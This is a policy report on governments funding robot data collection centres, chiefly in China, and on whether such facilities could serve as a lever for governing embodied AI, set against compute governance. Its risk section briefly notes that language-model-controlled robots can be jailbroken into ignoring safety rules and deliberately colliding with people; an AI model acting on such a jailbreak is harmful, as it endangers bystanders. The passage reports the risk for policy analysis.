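# Publicly Funded Robot Data Facilities as a Means of Governing Embodied AI

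## Robot training data and the idea of a governance lever

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Industry often calls it physical AI, and the usual term in China is embodied intelligence. Most recent systems learn to move from demonstration data, which are recordings of someone performing a task, with images, joint positions, forces and the outcome. These recordings are scarce because a person has to make each one with real objects. Governments, above all China's, now pay for data collection centres, which are buildings with robots, staged rooms or workstations, and paid operators who produce the recordings. Public money also goes to testbeds, where developers try out robots under observation, and to data commons, which are datasets that many users share under common rules.

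Whoever pays for a facility can set terms for using it. Policy researchers have worked out how governments might govern AI through compute, the computing power and chips that developers need to train and run models. A government might do something similar with robot data by requiring users of its facilities to meet safety standards, report accidents and near misses, or accept limits on what they do with the recordings. How well this would work depends largely on what the data are and how easily developers can get them elsewhere.

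### How a robot learns to fold a towel

Roboticists call the model that controls a robot's movements its policy. At each moment the policy takes in what the robot senses and returns commands for the motors. In imitation learning, engineers record a person doing the task through the robot and then fit the policy to the recording. Write $o_t$ for everything the robot senses at moment $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction in words, and $a_t$ for the command that the operator's movement produced. In its simplest form, training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make this sum small:

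$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The policy improves as its commands get closer to the operator's. Comparing the two requires a record of the operator's commands, $a_t$, and most problems with robot data stem from this requirement.

A single recorded demonstration is called an episode. Liu, Qin and colleagues, who are helping to draft an international standard for datasets of episodes, argue in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) that each episode must keep together information about the robot's body, the scene, the task, the execution and the outcome. A force reading, for instance, means little without a record of what the gripper was touching.

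A recording of two robot arms folding a crumpled towel involves a particular body, scene and task. The body matters because the same recorded numbers produce different movements on a different machine. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, hosts a recording from a two-arm robot with fourteen motors, seven in each arm. They move the waist, shoulder and elbow, roll the forearm, bend and turn the wrist, and work the gripper. The scene consists of the table, the towel and the cameras. Qiu and Yu (2026) used four cameras in *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning*. They stated the task as "Please fold the towel neatly on the table" and divided it into three stages: handling the towel as it lies, spreading it flat and folding it.

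As the operator folds the towel, a computer records what happens many times a second. For *XRoboToolkit* (2025), researchers recorded two robot arms folding a carpet, a task similar enough to show the scale of the data. Fifty times a second, they stored fourteen joint positions, fourteen commands and an image from each of three cameras. An average fold took 20 seconds, so each episode contains about 1,000 time steps, 28,000 numbers and 3,000 images. The clocks used to time these recordings have to agree. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a person and a robot approach each other at a combined two metres a second, a timing uncertainty of 100 milliseconds makes the distance between them uncertain by 20 centimetres.

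After a robot tries to fold a towel, someone has to decide whether the towel counts as folded. *FASTER* (2026) scored a robot's attempts in four steps (grasp, fold forward, grasp again, fold back) and gave half a point when the robot needed several tries to grasp the towel or left the fold out of line. A recorded demonstration can include similar scores.

The number of episodes in a dataset is a poor guide to what a robot trained on it will be able to do. The carpet team used 100 episodes to adapt π0, a general-purpose robot model that had already learned from other data. The adapted policy folded for half an hour without a failure, at about 30 seconds a fold, and picked the carpet up again when the grippers missed it. Qiu and Yu trained a policy on 200 complete towel folds that began from random crumples, but in testing the robot mostly stood still. They attribute this to the variety of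 starting positions and to making the policy learn each movement and the order of movements at the same time. Teaching the stages separately worked better. The two teams used different arms and different cloth, so the comparison is loose.

### Why the internet is not enough

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that robots lack an equivalent source because they need data that tie what a camera sees to physical states and actions. A laundry video shows hands and cloth but does not record joint angles, grip force or motor commands, so the $a_t$ in the sum above is missing. A written description of folding is even less useful. Web data do not teach a robot how hard to pull, but developers mix them into training because they help it recognise a towel and understand the word "fold".

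*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of existing robot datasets leave out touch. The paper's own dataset, which the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics built with Peking University, has 310,000 two-arm recordings, of which 12,000 (about 4 percent) include touch sensing.

Ye and colleagues arrange data sources as a pyramid. Recordings from real robots are at the top, because a robot can use them directly, and they are the most expensive to make. Data lower in the pyramid are easier to produce in bulk but harder to translate into robot movement.

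Most of the top layer comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. The operator moves a pair of controllers or a matching set of arms, and the robot copies the motion while a computer records it. *YUBI* (2026) points out that every station needs a robot and often a trained operator. Someone also has to reset the task after each attempt, for example by crumpling the towel again after it is folded. Hardware also limits collection. The teleoperated humanoid in *TWIST2* (2025) could fold three towels in a row before problems such as overheating motors interfered. For *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026), researchers gathered 40,098 teleoperated episodes of factory tasks, but at about 20 seconds each, these total only 219 hours.

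Handheld grippers let people record training data without a robot. A person holds a copy of the robot's gripper, fitted with a camera and motion tracking, and does the task by hand. The recording captures the gripper's path but not the arm's joint angles, which engineers must work out later for whichever robot will do the job. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) used such grippers to record sweater folding and kept both the 108 successful folds and the 78 failed ones. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) combines gripper and robot recordings in its 1,500 hours of housework. Sharing is limited because, according to *EgoLive* (2026), these grippers usually suit one robot design and transfer poorly to others.

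First-person video needs even less equipment. Contributors to *MobileEgo Anywhere* (2026) work while wearing an iPhone on a helmet, and software later reconstructs the 3D path of their hands. Some models learn to predict those hand movements, and engineers then calculate the joint angles that would bring a robot's hand to the same place. This narrows the gap between video and robot data, though several methods that *EgoKit* (2026) surveys still add some recordings from real robots.

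In simulation, software generates both the episodes and the commands that go with them. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from autonomous driving that an hour of real recordings costs about $180 and a comparable simulated hour $2.20, but they warn against applying it directly to humanoids. A policy trained in simulation may learn the simulator's errors about friction or how cloth hangs.

The remaining source of training data is robots already at work. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a system for warehouse robots, draws on data from machines in production as well as on teleoperation, handheld grippers and head cameras. A related technique lets a partly trained policy run while a person stands ready to take over. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) trained a policy on 200 ordinary demonstrations and then recorded 50 more episodes with human corrections, which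 show the robot how to recover from situations that a competent operator would avoid.

Teleoperation depends more than these other methods on a building full of robots, which is the kind of facility a government can fund and control. A worker can collect data with a phone on a helmet without using such a facility.

### What could go wrong, and what the rules miss

The case for governing these machines starts from the harm they could do. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones in *Embodied AI*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference as *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*.

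The evidence is strongest for physical risks. Researchers have shown that robots controlled by language models share the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, and that an attacker could use one to make a robot collide with people on purpose. Robots can also cause harm by accident. A household robot might set a full glass of milk on a tilted table because nothing in its training covered that case, and a policy that worked well in simulation may make errors in a real room.

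Surveillance is the main informational risk. Unlike a fixed security camera, a home robot carries its cameras and microphones from room to room, and its owner may never learn where the recordings go. The economic risks are lost jobs and a concentration of wealth and power among robot owners. Perlo and colleagues list discrimination, unclear responsibility for accidents and unhealthy attachment to machines as social risks. The economic and social risks are largely projections, and some of the scenarios, such as a coup aided by robots, are far beyond what robots now on the market can do.

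Existing law covers parts of this. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires safety tests for many kinds of robots, including tests of emergency stops and of the risk of trapping someone inside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, liable while a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues find that such rules suit machines with a narrow job. A car keeps to the road, and the Machinery Regulation limits a machine to its "defined task and movement space". A general-purpose robot may go into homes, shops and schools, and no country has a settled procedure for certifying that it is safe in all of them. Regulators would also struggle to test it, because few safety benchmarks for embodied AI exist and no law requires their use.

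Oversight after a robot goes on sale is just as unsettled. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory, though a maker who kept everything for a year would seem to satisfy both. They also ask whether users, the government or some private body should do the monitoring, which is harder to answer. They find hardly any rules on job losses or emotional dependence on robots.

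They make five recommendations. Governments should fund research on the safety of embodied AI and require certification before deployment, with a document for each system that states how its developer trained it and where it may operate. Industry should write standards faster than legislators can, including one for "black boxes" that preserve data from the minutes before an accident. Lawmakers should settle who is liable when a fully autonomous robot hurts someone, and should prepare for the economic and social upheaval. They don't propose using publicly funded data facilities as a means of control. The closest they come is suggesting a national laboratory for testing robots as one way to run certification. Their survey also covers only the US, the UK and the EU, so it omits China, where the question of public data facilities is most pressing.

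### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

A governance lever is an input or service that developers need and that a government can use to see, steer or restrict what they do. These three capacities are based on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that control over compute would strengthen each of them. They arrived at the list by trial and error, know of no standard one, and accept that the categories overlap. They wrote about chips, so the robot examples below are extrapolations.

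*Visibility* is the ability to know who is developing and using AI, and how. A data collection centre that lends out robot stations has a record of which company used which robot for which task. If a developer started recording thousands of episodes of lifting frail patients out of bed, the ministry that funds the centre could find out long before the product reached a hospital.

*Allocation* means distributing resources to influence which systems get built and who builds them. Ye and colleagues write that the field lacks recordings of failure and recovery, among other things. A government could give free hours at its stations to teams that record robots losing their grip and recovering, or stopping when a child walks into the room.

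*Enforcement* is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. For example, a centre might shut out a developer that had concealed an injury. This also shows the overlap, because the centre enforces the rule by changing who gets the resource.

Enforcement looks like the weakest of the three for robot data. Locking a developer out hurts it only if it has no other source, and Ye and colleagues alone have put more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings, some of them simulated, into a common format for anyone to use. Sastry and colleagues chose compute partly because chips are physical and few firms can make them, whereas data are easy to copy. But they also argue that public subsidies for compute should come with oversight, because poorly supervised science funding has at times paid for unjustifiably risky research. That reasoning does not depend on scarcity, so it would also apply to a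 subsidised robot station, even if the developer could have rented one elsewhere.

Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. It takes its account of the harms from research on embodied AI and the three capacities from the debate about compute. The closest practical evidence comes from publicly funded research and autonomous vehicle testing, where authorities have attached conditions to money, data and road access for years.

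## What governments are building and paying for

China was the first country to build data collection centres in large numbers. The fullest account of them is *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a survey by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Chinese sources call the centres embodied-intelligence training grounds. Firms that run them, including the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, helped write the survey. These firms had little reason to exaggerate the centres' faults, so the survey's criticisms are easier to believe than its forecasts.

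CAICT defines a training ground as infrastructure for developing and applying embodied AI in a real physical environment. A full training ground produces data, trains models, checks whether a robot can do its job and uses the results to improve the next round. Most centres only record, label and deliver data, and leave the training to their customers.

By the end of June 2026, CAICT counted more than 70 centres in operation and another 46 under construction or planned. Zhejiang province had 14, according to Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026), while Beijing, Shandong, Jiangsu and Guangdong had eight each. Growth has been fast, but the rate is unclear because earlier counts differ. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* gives at least 30 centres at the end of 2025, and El.kz gives more than 40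 state-backed ones. CAICT describes its figures as incomplete and includes centres that companies built with their own money, so the number of publicly funded centres is lower than 70, and nobody has published it.

### Who pays and who runs the centres

A province, city or district usually provides the site, money or favourable policies for a publicly backed centre, and a robot company, research institute or innovation centre builds and runs it. Between 2024 and June 2026, eighteen provincial-level governments issued more than 40 policy documents supporting such projects.

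Who owns and runs these centres varies a good deal. In Qingdao the city's civil affairs bureau leads a centre for elder-care robots and provides the care settings. Yang and Chi explain in China Electronics News (2026) that the national pilot base in Hangzhou has mixed ownership, with a state-owned company leading and robot firms and potential business users taking part. More than 140 robots train there in over 40 workplace scenes. Xinhua's *China's robot school gets down to business* (2026) lists kitchens, farms and a dimly lit mock mine tunnel among them. Other centres are private. AgiBot built its data factory in Shanghai mainly to train its own robots, and the retailer JD.com built one around its warehouses and delivery business.

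Besides data, local governments hope a centre will attract robot testing, data services and equipment makers to the area, according to CAICT. The provincial centre in Guangdong introduces robot makers to manufacturers, hospitals and energy companies that might use their robots, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). The founder of a Hangzhou robot firm told Xinhua that training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, and that the pilot base now offers everything in one place. This is the clearest evidence that developers value access to such facilities, but the founder's firm is a tenant of the base and Xinhua is the state news agency.

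The centres also give robot makers a market. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that data collection accounted for about a fifth of China's humanoid shipments in 2025, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). A government that uses its centres to keep local robot makers in business may hesitate to impose conditions that would drive them to another province.

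### The Shijingshan centre

A humanoid robot data training centre covering 3,000 square metres opened in April 2025 in Shougang Park, in Beijing's western Shijingshan district. According to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025), the district provided the venue, funding and help with practice scenes, while Ruiqing (Beijing) Robotics provided the equipment, staff and managers.

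A much larger second phase opened that autumn. The Shijingshan District government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes 16 full-size scenes from factories, homes and elder care on a 10,000-square-metre floor. The district built this phase with Leju, a robot maker whose 1.66-metre humanoids practise there. Hou's *Domestic reboot* (2026), published in *China Daily*, reports that the centre had about 100 robots and nearly 200 trainers.

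Trainers use headsets and control levers to guide the robots remotely through tasks such as lifting a medicine bottle out of a cabinet. Each robot carries three cameras as well as joint and force sensors, according to Sputnik's *Inside Beijing’s Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026), which republishes reporting by the *Global Times*. Between attempts, the trainers may dim the lights, put an obstacle in front of a cup or change its contents. If a cup falls, they keep the recording because robots also have to learn to recognize mistakes. Staff then clean and label the recordings.

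Tashan Technology runs the third phase, which concentrates on touch. The company records, for example, how much force a hand needs to plug in and unplug a USB connector. Two further phases will support model training. At least three companies therefore share what looks from outside like a single public facility, and a district that wanted one safety rule for the whole facility would have to write it into its agreements with each company.

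The centre's output is hard to compare with anyone else's because its records last anywhere from seconds to minutes. In October 2025 the district government reported more than 6 million data points a year, and six months later the centre's director gave Hou a figure of more than 8 million records. Eight million records would be about 22,000 hours of data at ten seconds each, or about 133,000 hours at a minute each. A funder that paid or set conditions by the record would first have to define a record.

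The centre sells to factories that want a robot for a particular workstation, to developers of robot models and to data-trading platforms. In July 2026 its manager expected to sign a first overseas deal in September. Some of its robots are already in use at the carmaker FAW Hongqi, where the director says they are about 70 percent as efficient as a skilled worker. None of these accounts mentions a safety condition that a customer must accept before buying the data.

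### What an hour of data costs

The finances look weak, and the best-documented case is in the southern region of Guangxi. TechNode's *UBTECH’s Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) reported that the robot maker UBTech won a 126 million yuan contract in October 2025 to equip a data collection and testing centre there. The Reuters investigation *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Chen, Baptista and Park, 2026) puts the sum at $18 million and describes the centre in the city of Liuzhou, which Reuters visited in April 2026.

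At the centre, more than 100 humanoids stood in rows, and about a dozen trainers guided some of them through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, compared with 50 for an experienced trainer. One staff member said the robots could do simple tasks at only 20 percent of a human's speed or output. That is well below the figure from Shijingshan, but the tasks differ and no independent party measured either figure. The centre hopes to sell data to factories. Three staff members acknowledged that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because it is expensive to run and its data sell for little.

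CAICT's figures suggest that Liuzhou is not unusual. A centre of several thousand square metres costs between tens of millions and more than 100 million yuan to build, and the robots are the largest single expense. CAICT cites an estimate that an hour of usable teleoperated data costs about 275 yuan to produce at a large centre, including wages, staging and equipment wear. At a small centre, it can cost several thousand yuan. Buyers pay several hundred to around a thousand yuan for an hour recorded on a robot, and only about 100 yuan for simple recordings people make without one.

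On these prices, CAICT calculates that a centre that cost 50 million yuan and sold 100,000 hours of data a year would need more than three years to recover the investment. It calls this the ideal case, since it assumes that every hour is sold. The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan falls far short of that. According to Emirates247, the centre cost 200 million yuan, and its 70 trainers and 46 robots produce about 100 usable hours a day. If it worked every day of the year and sold every hour for 1,000 yuan, it would take in about 37 million yuan a year and need more than five years to recover its cost, even before paying its trainers.

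Some public money goes to the buyers of robot data. Beijing's E-Town technology zone gives robotics firms vouchers to purchase data, and Yang and Chi report that Shenzhen issued nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for model training in 2025. Governments also buy robots. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed public tenders and found that Chinese state bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier.

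A centre that cannot survive without subsidy is in no position to refuse a reporting duty, which helps a government that wants to attach conditions to its funding. However, customers who object to a condition can refuse it, and losing their business would increase the centre's losses.

### Who owns the recordings

Most buyers are leading Chinese developers of robots and robot models, and universities are the next largest group. It is less clear exactly what they are buying, because one party may own the site, another the robot, and a third may employ the person guiding it. CAICT warns that the division of rights among these parties is unclear, which holds back sales and may expose centres to legal disputes.

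According to Yang and Chi, those who collect data mostly keep it for their own use. AgiBot supplies its collection system to partner centres around the country and adds their recordings to its own. To help prevent disputes, JD.com opened a trading platform in April 2026 with details of how each dataset was collected and what a buyer may do with it.

A city that pays for a robot data centre and its equipment can decide who comes in. But if it has not secured rights over the recordings, it would struggle to set terms for their use once they leave the centre. The agreements that cover these rights are rarely public.

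### The faults that CAICT finds

CAICT lists duplication first. Over 60 percent of centres cover at least three industries, and 44 percent of these general-purpose centres offer the same combination of factory, home and shop. Within each scene, operators choose tasks that are easy to record, show to visitors and standardise. In the home, these are folding clothes and towels and tidying tables. Hardly any operators record a robot pulling tangled wet washing out of a machine and hanging it up. The table-tidying recordings also tend to use only a few types of table and arrangements of objects, so a robot trained on them may fail with an unfamiliar table or arrangement.

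Yang and Chi, who work at another state research institute, find the same waste in elder care. Companies each make their own recordings of robots feeding people and helping them out of bed, although the tasks hardly differ from one care home to the next. Yang and Chi want a national body to plan this data collection once for everyone. That body could also commission recordings of robots failing and recovering, which companies have little reason to stage when they are under pressure to sell hours of data.

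The second fault is that the centres produce less than their capacity. CAICT expects the centres now open to produce on the order of ten million hours of data in 2026, but it estimates the world's entire stock of high-quality real-world robot data at between several hundred thousand and a million hours. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the capacity is idle or most of the recordings are poor. Deliveries by one of the better-equipped centres also suggest a shortfall. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which made the RoboMIND dataset, has more than 150 robots at its base and had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. If all 70 centres had delivered as much, the total would have been about 2 million hours.

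Much of the recorded data is lost before it can be used. Staff have to synchronise the sensors, label each stage of a movement and throw out bad attempts. Centres disagree about what counts as success and whether to keep failures. According to CAICT, when Alibaba's Qwen team checked whether the commands matched the robot's movement in RoboMIND recordings from one type of arm, 81 percent of the recordings failed.

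The third fault is that data circulates poorly. Robots have different bodies, which limits who would want a given recording. Nearly every embodied AI company has its own data factory and treats its methods as a trade secret. Buyers can seldom test a dataset before paying for it. The first sale of an embodied AI dataset on a Chinese data exchange took place only in early 2026.

The last fault is that the centres lack a lasting business model. Most have been open for less than a year, and CAICT expects some to fail or shrink to a narrower service such as testing. China's state planning agency had already warned of a bubble in humanoid robots in November 2025, while promising to support more training and testing facilities, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025).

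CAICT's preferred remedy is "training as a service", in which a developer would rent robots, staged rooms, computing power and test runs together, and pay by the hour or by the amount of data used. Access conditions would be easier to apply than when buyers take away their own copies of a dataset, because a developer who trains and tests on the premises depends on the operator throughout, and the operator sees what the robot does.

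CAICT also expects collection to spread from central buildings into working factories, shops and homes, and it warns that centres which only sell data will lose their advantage once large numbers of deployed robots send back their own recordings. This would weaken those conditions, because rules applied at the centres would cover a shrinking share of the data.

### What the national plans require

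Two national plans from June 2026 shape much of this spending. One, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), covers datasets in general. It appeared as a draft in April and in final form on 8 June. The agency wants tested datasets in important fields by the end of 2028, and the draft names embodied AI as one of those fields. It calls for more recordings of real machines interacting with their surroundings, supplemented by simulated data. Local governments are to set aside money for buying data, and state-owned enterprises are to be among the leading customers.

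The draft does ban the illegal collection or use of sensitive data, tell dataset builders to guard against bias and discrimination, and promote common quality standards and traceable records. These provisions govern how people make and handle a dataset, but they do not cover the robot that learns from it or the person that robot might injure.

The plan's national dataset platform could nevertheless serve as a register that gives regulators some visibility. The National Data Administration opened the platform for trial operation in April, and by the end of May it had certified 516 organisations and released 1,350 datasets, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). The agency presents the platform as a service for people who make and use data, and nobody has proposed using it for oversight.

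The other plan deals with robots directly. On 9 June the industry ministry and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central government's companies, announced a programme of "real-scene training", in which robots learn in actual workplaces. It covers ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, along with centrally owned state firms (China Electronics News, 2026). Each region must identify at least 20 priority scenes where developers can train, test and verify robots.

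The two bodies want more than 100 high-value uses for such robots by the end of 2026. They also have a target of 10,000 machines. *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) and Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describe this target as 10,000 humanoids in commercial use. Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”*, describes it as building the capacity to deploy robots on that scale, which is an easier goal to meet.

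The programme sets some safety aims for officials. Xinhua's summary lists better "identity card" records for each robot, continued work on managing safe cooperation between robots and people, and experiments with robot insurance. Regions and companies that do well will get preferential treatment in policies, standards and projects. The summary does not mention any safety test that a developer must pass before entering a site, or any duty to report an injury.

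The Beijing municipal government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）* reproduces the planning form that regions and state firms fill in, along with a worked example. In the example, a humanoid plugs test connectors carrying several hundred volts into finished battery packs, a job that exposes human workers to electrical arcs. The robot has to identify parts with at least 98 percent accuracy, place the connector to within half a millimetre, finish in 15 seconds and succeed 99 percent of the time. Other columns are for the partners, the type of robot and the number to deploy by November. The form has no column for accidents, near misses or safety tests, even though the reason for using a robot in the example is that the work is dangerous.

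Yang and Chi describe a platform in E-Town that manages humanoids throughout their service lives and already covers more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. Adding accident records to a system like this would not require much new infrastructure.

Local subsidy rules do no more for safety than the national plans do. Minhang, a district of Shanghai, pays up to 30 percent of what a company spends on developing robot components, capped at 30 million yuan. The Minhang District Economic Commission's *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026) requires recipients to operate lawfully, keep sound accounts and have a good credit record. A robot maker with a poor safety record could meet these requirements if it had broken no law.

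The strictest control on robot recordings applies to exports. In May 2026 a Tianjin branch of the sensor company Paxini sold data abroad under the local free-trade zone's data export rules. CAICT notes that the product contained no personal information and no "important data", a category that Chinese law restricts. Officials can therefore already decide who may receive which robot recordings. So far they have used that power for data security. The closest thing to a safety check on the centres themselves is a draft standard that would rate them from one to five stars, with risk control among the criteria.

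### Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States

Japan has focused on a shared pool of robot data. The AI Robot Association, which Japanese companies and researchers set up in December 2024, aims to collect 100,000 hours of data and train a general-purpose robot model on it. The Wuhan centre would need almost three years to record that much at its present rate, though the total is only about 1 percent of what CAICT expects from China's centres in a single year. One association could agree on access conditions more easily than 70 centres under different local governments, but its members would have to want conditions that would bind them.

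South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025 with about 40 companies, universities and institutes. It set out to produce a common AI model for robots by 2028 and to bring public and private investment above 1 trillion won by 2030. Companies also build their own training sites. LG Electronics, for example, is converting a research campus in Seoul into a training centre with replica homes and factories, where its CLOiD household robot will collect data.

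The European Union pays mainly for testing. In 2023 the European Commission and member states started four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Each is a network of laboratories and real sites in several countries. A small company with a new farm robot can try it on a working farm, get technical help and receive advice on EU rules, often at a reduced price. Robots reach the facilities shortly before they go on sale, when safety problems are easiest to recognise, but no EU law requires companies to use the facilities before selling a robot. Europe has also begun to collect training data. The Technical University of Munich and the German robot maker NEURA Robotics are building a centre, RoboGym, to record humanoids doing industrial and household tasks.

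The United States has public robotics institutes and test laboratories but no national programme for robot data. The ARM Institute in Pittsburgh, which the Defense Department helped found in 2017, runs joint projects on manufacturing robots for its members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology develops ways to measure how well robots perform. The large data collection sites belong to companies. CAICT lists Apptronik's "robot park" in Austin, Texas; Figure AI's factory; and a hall in Massachusetts where the start-up Tutor Intelligence uses 100 robots for data collection and training. The federal government has been more willing to act on the robots themselves. In July 2026 the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, citing risks of disruption and cyberattack.

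An American agency that wanted to govern embodied AI through data facilities would therefore have to start funding them or regulate private sites by law. China's local governments already pay for the buildings and could write conditions into the next round of agreements. The table compares the main public programmes, and its last column lists the conditions that now apply to users.

| Programme | Payer | Operator | Output | Users | Existing conditions |
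|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shijingshan centre, Beijing | District government, with equipment from companies | Ruiqing, Leju and Tashan Technology in different phases | Teleoperated and touch recordings | Factories, model developers, data-trading platforms | No robot-safety duty reported |
| Liuzhou centre, Guangxi | Regional government, with continuing subsidy | Local centre using UBTech robots | Recordings of factory and service tasks | Factories, as intended buyers | No robot-safety duty reported |
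| National pilot base, Hangzhou | State-owned and private partners | Mixed-ownership body under a state-owned company | Training and testing in over 40 scenes | Robot makers and companies that may deploy robots | No robot-safety duty reported |
| Real-scene training, China | Mainly provinces and central state firms | Host workplaces with robot companies | Robots trained in real jobs, and recordings of their work | Robot makers and host workplaces | Performance targets; safety management as a general aim |
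| AI Robot Association, Japan | Government and members | The association | Shared data, with a target of 100,000 hours, and a robot model | Members and other developers | Association's own terms |
| K-Humanoid Alliance, South Korea | Government and companies | Companies, universities and institutes | Common robot model | Alliance members | Project terms |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities, EU | European Commission and member states | Networks of laboratories and test sites | Tests, technical help and advice on rules | Technology companies, especially small ones | Service agreements; use is voluntary |
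| ARM Institute and federal test laboratories, US | Federal government, with members' contributions at ARM | The institute and federal agencies | Joint projects and test methods | Manufacturers, robot makers and researchers | Membership or project terms |

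## How robot data compares with computing power as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern AI through compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate data lower on all four counts, mainly because anyone can copy a file. Robot data are a partial exception because each recording is made in a physical place, with a person, some objects and often a robot, and a government can control a place more easily than a file.

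### Why chips are easier to control than files

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and equipment on that scale is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centre around it may cover several football fields. Its owner needs permits and a power supply before training can begin.

Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. The owner can refuse to rent one or disconnect a user who breaks the rules, and a chip running one developer's work cannot run another's at the same time. Chips are also easy to measure, since an inspector can count them and look up each type's speed and memory.

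All of this is easier because a few companies dominate the supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer could not quickly produce an alternative.

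Data have a "copy problem" because anyone who has downloaded a public file can easily pass it on, even if the publisher takes the original down. Contracts and criminal law help, but they work poorly across borders. The American government had a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues still rate data medium on excludability, because an owner can keep files private before publication. They also rate data medium on quantifiability, but low on detectability and concentration.

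Control over an input is useful only if the input matters. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and that developers kept buying more because it reliably improved their models. Robot data would likewise have to reliably improve the models that run robots for control over it to be useful.

### How the argument has fared since 2024

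Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The American government continues to take advantage of this concentration. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

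Smugglers get around these controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge supercomputers.

Better algorithms are a slower but more serious problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continues, someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for a regulator to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. Robot developers often fine-tune existing models, as the carpet-folding team did with π0. A rule that applied only above a high compute threshold might therefore cover the maker of a general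 robot model but miss the companies that fine-tune it to lift patients.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute controls persist because they fit the export-control systems governments already had.

Some researchers have considered data as another target for regulation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that limiting computing power may not keep powerful AI out of many hands, and lists data among the things governments might regulate instead. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should consider the size and content of datasets, because a small model with the right data can outperform a much larger one. They compare two models that pick out objects in images. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 81.7 on a common benchmark, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored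 73.4. The comparison is good evidence that model size is a poor guide to risk, but it does not show that a government could control the data.

### The building and the files it produces

A data collection centre and the recordings it sells differ sharply on the four properties. The ratings for robot facilities and files in this table are inferences, because Sastry and colleagues did not rate robot data separately.

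| Property | Compute, per Sastry and colleagues | Data in general, per Sastry and colleagues | Robot data facility | Robot data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | High if publicly funded, lower if private | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | High at any one site | Medium before release, very low afterwards |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium for volume, low for usefulness |
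| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Low | Low |

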